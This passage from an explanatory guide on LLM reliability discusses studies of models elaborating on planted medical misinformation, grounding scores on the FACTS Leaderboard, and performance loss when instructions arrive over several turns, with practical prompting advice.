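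Medical Economics (2025) described the prompt in the first study as a one-line caution, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of quotations or requests for clarification. Every case also contained an invented detail, so a model that doubted every unfamiliar term would have scored perfectly. Such a model would be a poor assistant to a doctor whose patient has a rare disease.

In these studies, an instruction to use only the supplied text would not have excluded the false detail, because the detail was part of that text. The instruction might have made the model more willing to accept it. Omar told Medical Economics that the models often expanded on the misinformation with confident explanations of conditions that don't exist. This looks like snowballing from an error that the user introduced, but the hallucination rates don't show whether the models would have rejected their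 explanations in a fresh session.

One way to reduce this risk is to let the model use outside knowledge to raise doubts but not to supply facts. For example, the prompt could include, "If anything in the report looks wrong or unfamiliar, tell me separately." None of these studies tested that wording.

### Staying within a document

A model given an accurate source may still misread it or add facts from memory. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google, measured how well answers stay within a supplied document as part of a larger set of tests. The table compares some of its scores for long answers based on documents with scores for short factual questions that the models answered from memory.

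| Model | Answers based on documents | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

The best model failed on about a quarter of the document answers. Automated judges scored each answer as a whole, so a single unsupported claim may have been enough to fail a long answer, and the share of false claims was probably much lower. Google designed the test, and its models took three of the top four places on documents.

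A model that knows more is not necessarily better at keeping to a source. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro when answering from memory but 5 points lower when answering from supplied documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly from memory but was among the best with documents. A user who mainly works from supplied material therefore can't rely on a model's general reputation for accuracy. These models have newer successors, which may rank differently.

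The scores do not separate misreadings from facts the model added from its training. Added facts can be hard to notice because they may be true. If Harbour Ferries were a real company, a model might take its profit for an earlier year from training and present it as the figure for 2025. The instruction to use only the report makes this less likely but does not prevent it, because the instruction only adds text to the context and does not remove what the model learned in training.

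A program can catch some of these additions. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital system in which a language model summarises a patient's readings. The prompt contains every number the summary should need and tells the model to introduce nothing else. A filter then rejects any summary with a number it can't trace to the prompt. According to the paper, this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation", so a summary can pass the filter and still misinterpret the readings.

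In the ferry example, such a filter would reject an invented profit of £2.1 million. But it would accept the claim that the company carried 388,000 passengers in 2025, because that number appears in the report as the figure for 2024. It would also reject the correct growth rate of 6.2% unless someone had calculated it beforehand and put it in the prompt. A person can do better by searching the document for each number and reading the sentence around it.

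The sample prompt allows calculations because the report does not state the 6.2% growth rate, and a model that took "use only the report" literally might refuse to give it. Users who want a summary, a comparison or a conclusion should say what kind of inference they will accept.

The answer "Not in the report" also applies only to the report. Harbour Ferries may have published its profit in another document, or the user may have pasted in only half of the report.

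### Requests that arrive in pieces

When the request itself leaves out information, the model has to guess what the user wants before it can look for an answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about mobile phones. Every statement in that reply could be true, but it wouldn't answer the user's question.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) studied what happens when a user gives the details of a task over several turns. They took 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task, including maths problems, programming and database queries, and split each into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

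In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. If the melting is mentioned last, a model that has already answered will probably have said 3 hours, which was correct given the information so far. Melting removes 8 snowballs an hour, leaving a gain of 12, so the model has to abandon its first answer to reach the correct one, 5 hours.

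Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, for instance, wrote correct database queries 93.0% of the time when given complete instructions and 46.0% of the time when given them in pieces. Splitting the instructions lost little information, since the models kept 95.1% of their original scores on average when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message.

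The models' reliability fell more than their capability. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs with bad ones. The 90th-percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, so the same request could go well in one conversation and badly in the next. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

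Laban and Hayashi found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too much on their own earlier attempts. One comparison shows how much the earlier conversation can hurt performance. The simulated user ended some conversations by repeating all the pieces in one message, which gave the model the same information as when it received everything in a single message at the start.

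| Model | All pieces in one message | In pieces | In pieces, then all repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 59.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4% | 50.4% | 66.5% |

Repeating everything helped, but GPT-4o still scored about 14 points lower than it did without the earlier turns, and GPT-4o mini about 18 points lower. Those turns contained the models' premature answers, so the gap is consistent with self-conditioning. The extra length may also have contributed. Repeating the known details at every turn helped less, with scores of 65.3% and 61.8%. (Laban and Hayashi call this method "snowball", but it has no connection with hallucination snowballing.)

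They advise users to start a new conversation when one goes wrong and to put all the requirements in the first message of the new one. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it so far and copying the result into the new conversation. The user should read the summary before copying it, because the model may have included its own assumptions among the user's requirements.

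*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) challenges this interpretation, arguing that an early assumption or tentative answer is not simply a mistake and that the simulated users were unusually passive in not correcting wrong assumptions. A real user who saw the answer "3 hours" might reply that the snowballs melt. Rewriting the user's input to make the intention clearer recovered much of the lost performance across several models.

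Laban and Hayashi think their simulation probably understates the problem, because every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the necessary information and real ones often don't. A real user who notices a wrong assumption can correct it early, but one who doesn't know the subject may never notice.

### When to ask

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* shows what can happen when a model answers too early, but not whether telling it to ask would help. The researchers deliberately left out that instruction because they wanted to measure the models' default behaviour. *AbstentionBench* doesn't show whether the instruction helps either, because it gives the same credit for "I don't know" as for a good question. A direct test would mix clear and ambiguous requests, with and without the instruction, and count the ambiguous requests the model asked about and the clear ones it questioned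 needlessly.

Whether a question is worth asking depends on what a wrong guess would cost. If q is the chance that the model picks the wrong meaning, asking saves time on average when:

q × time lost to a wrong answer > time taken by the question

Suppose answering a clarifying question takes the user one minute, and a report based on the wrong meaning wastes 20 minutes. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5%. If a wrong guess would waste only two minutes, the chance has to be above 50%.

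Sometimes the model can cover both meanings instead of asking. For Harbour Ferries, reading "Passenger numbers rose by 6.2% and ticket revenue by 3.9%" takes less time than answering a question. The prompt could tell the model to give both answers if they are short, to ask only if the choice would change most of the work, and to put all its questions in one message.

Asking has a drawback, because the user's reply splits the request across turns. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Laban and Hayashi found that both became much less reliable even when the instructions arrived in only two pieces. Asking before answering at least keeps a premature answer out of the context. For important work, the user can also add the missing details to the original request and send it in a new session.
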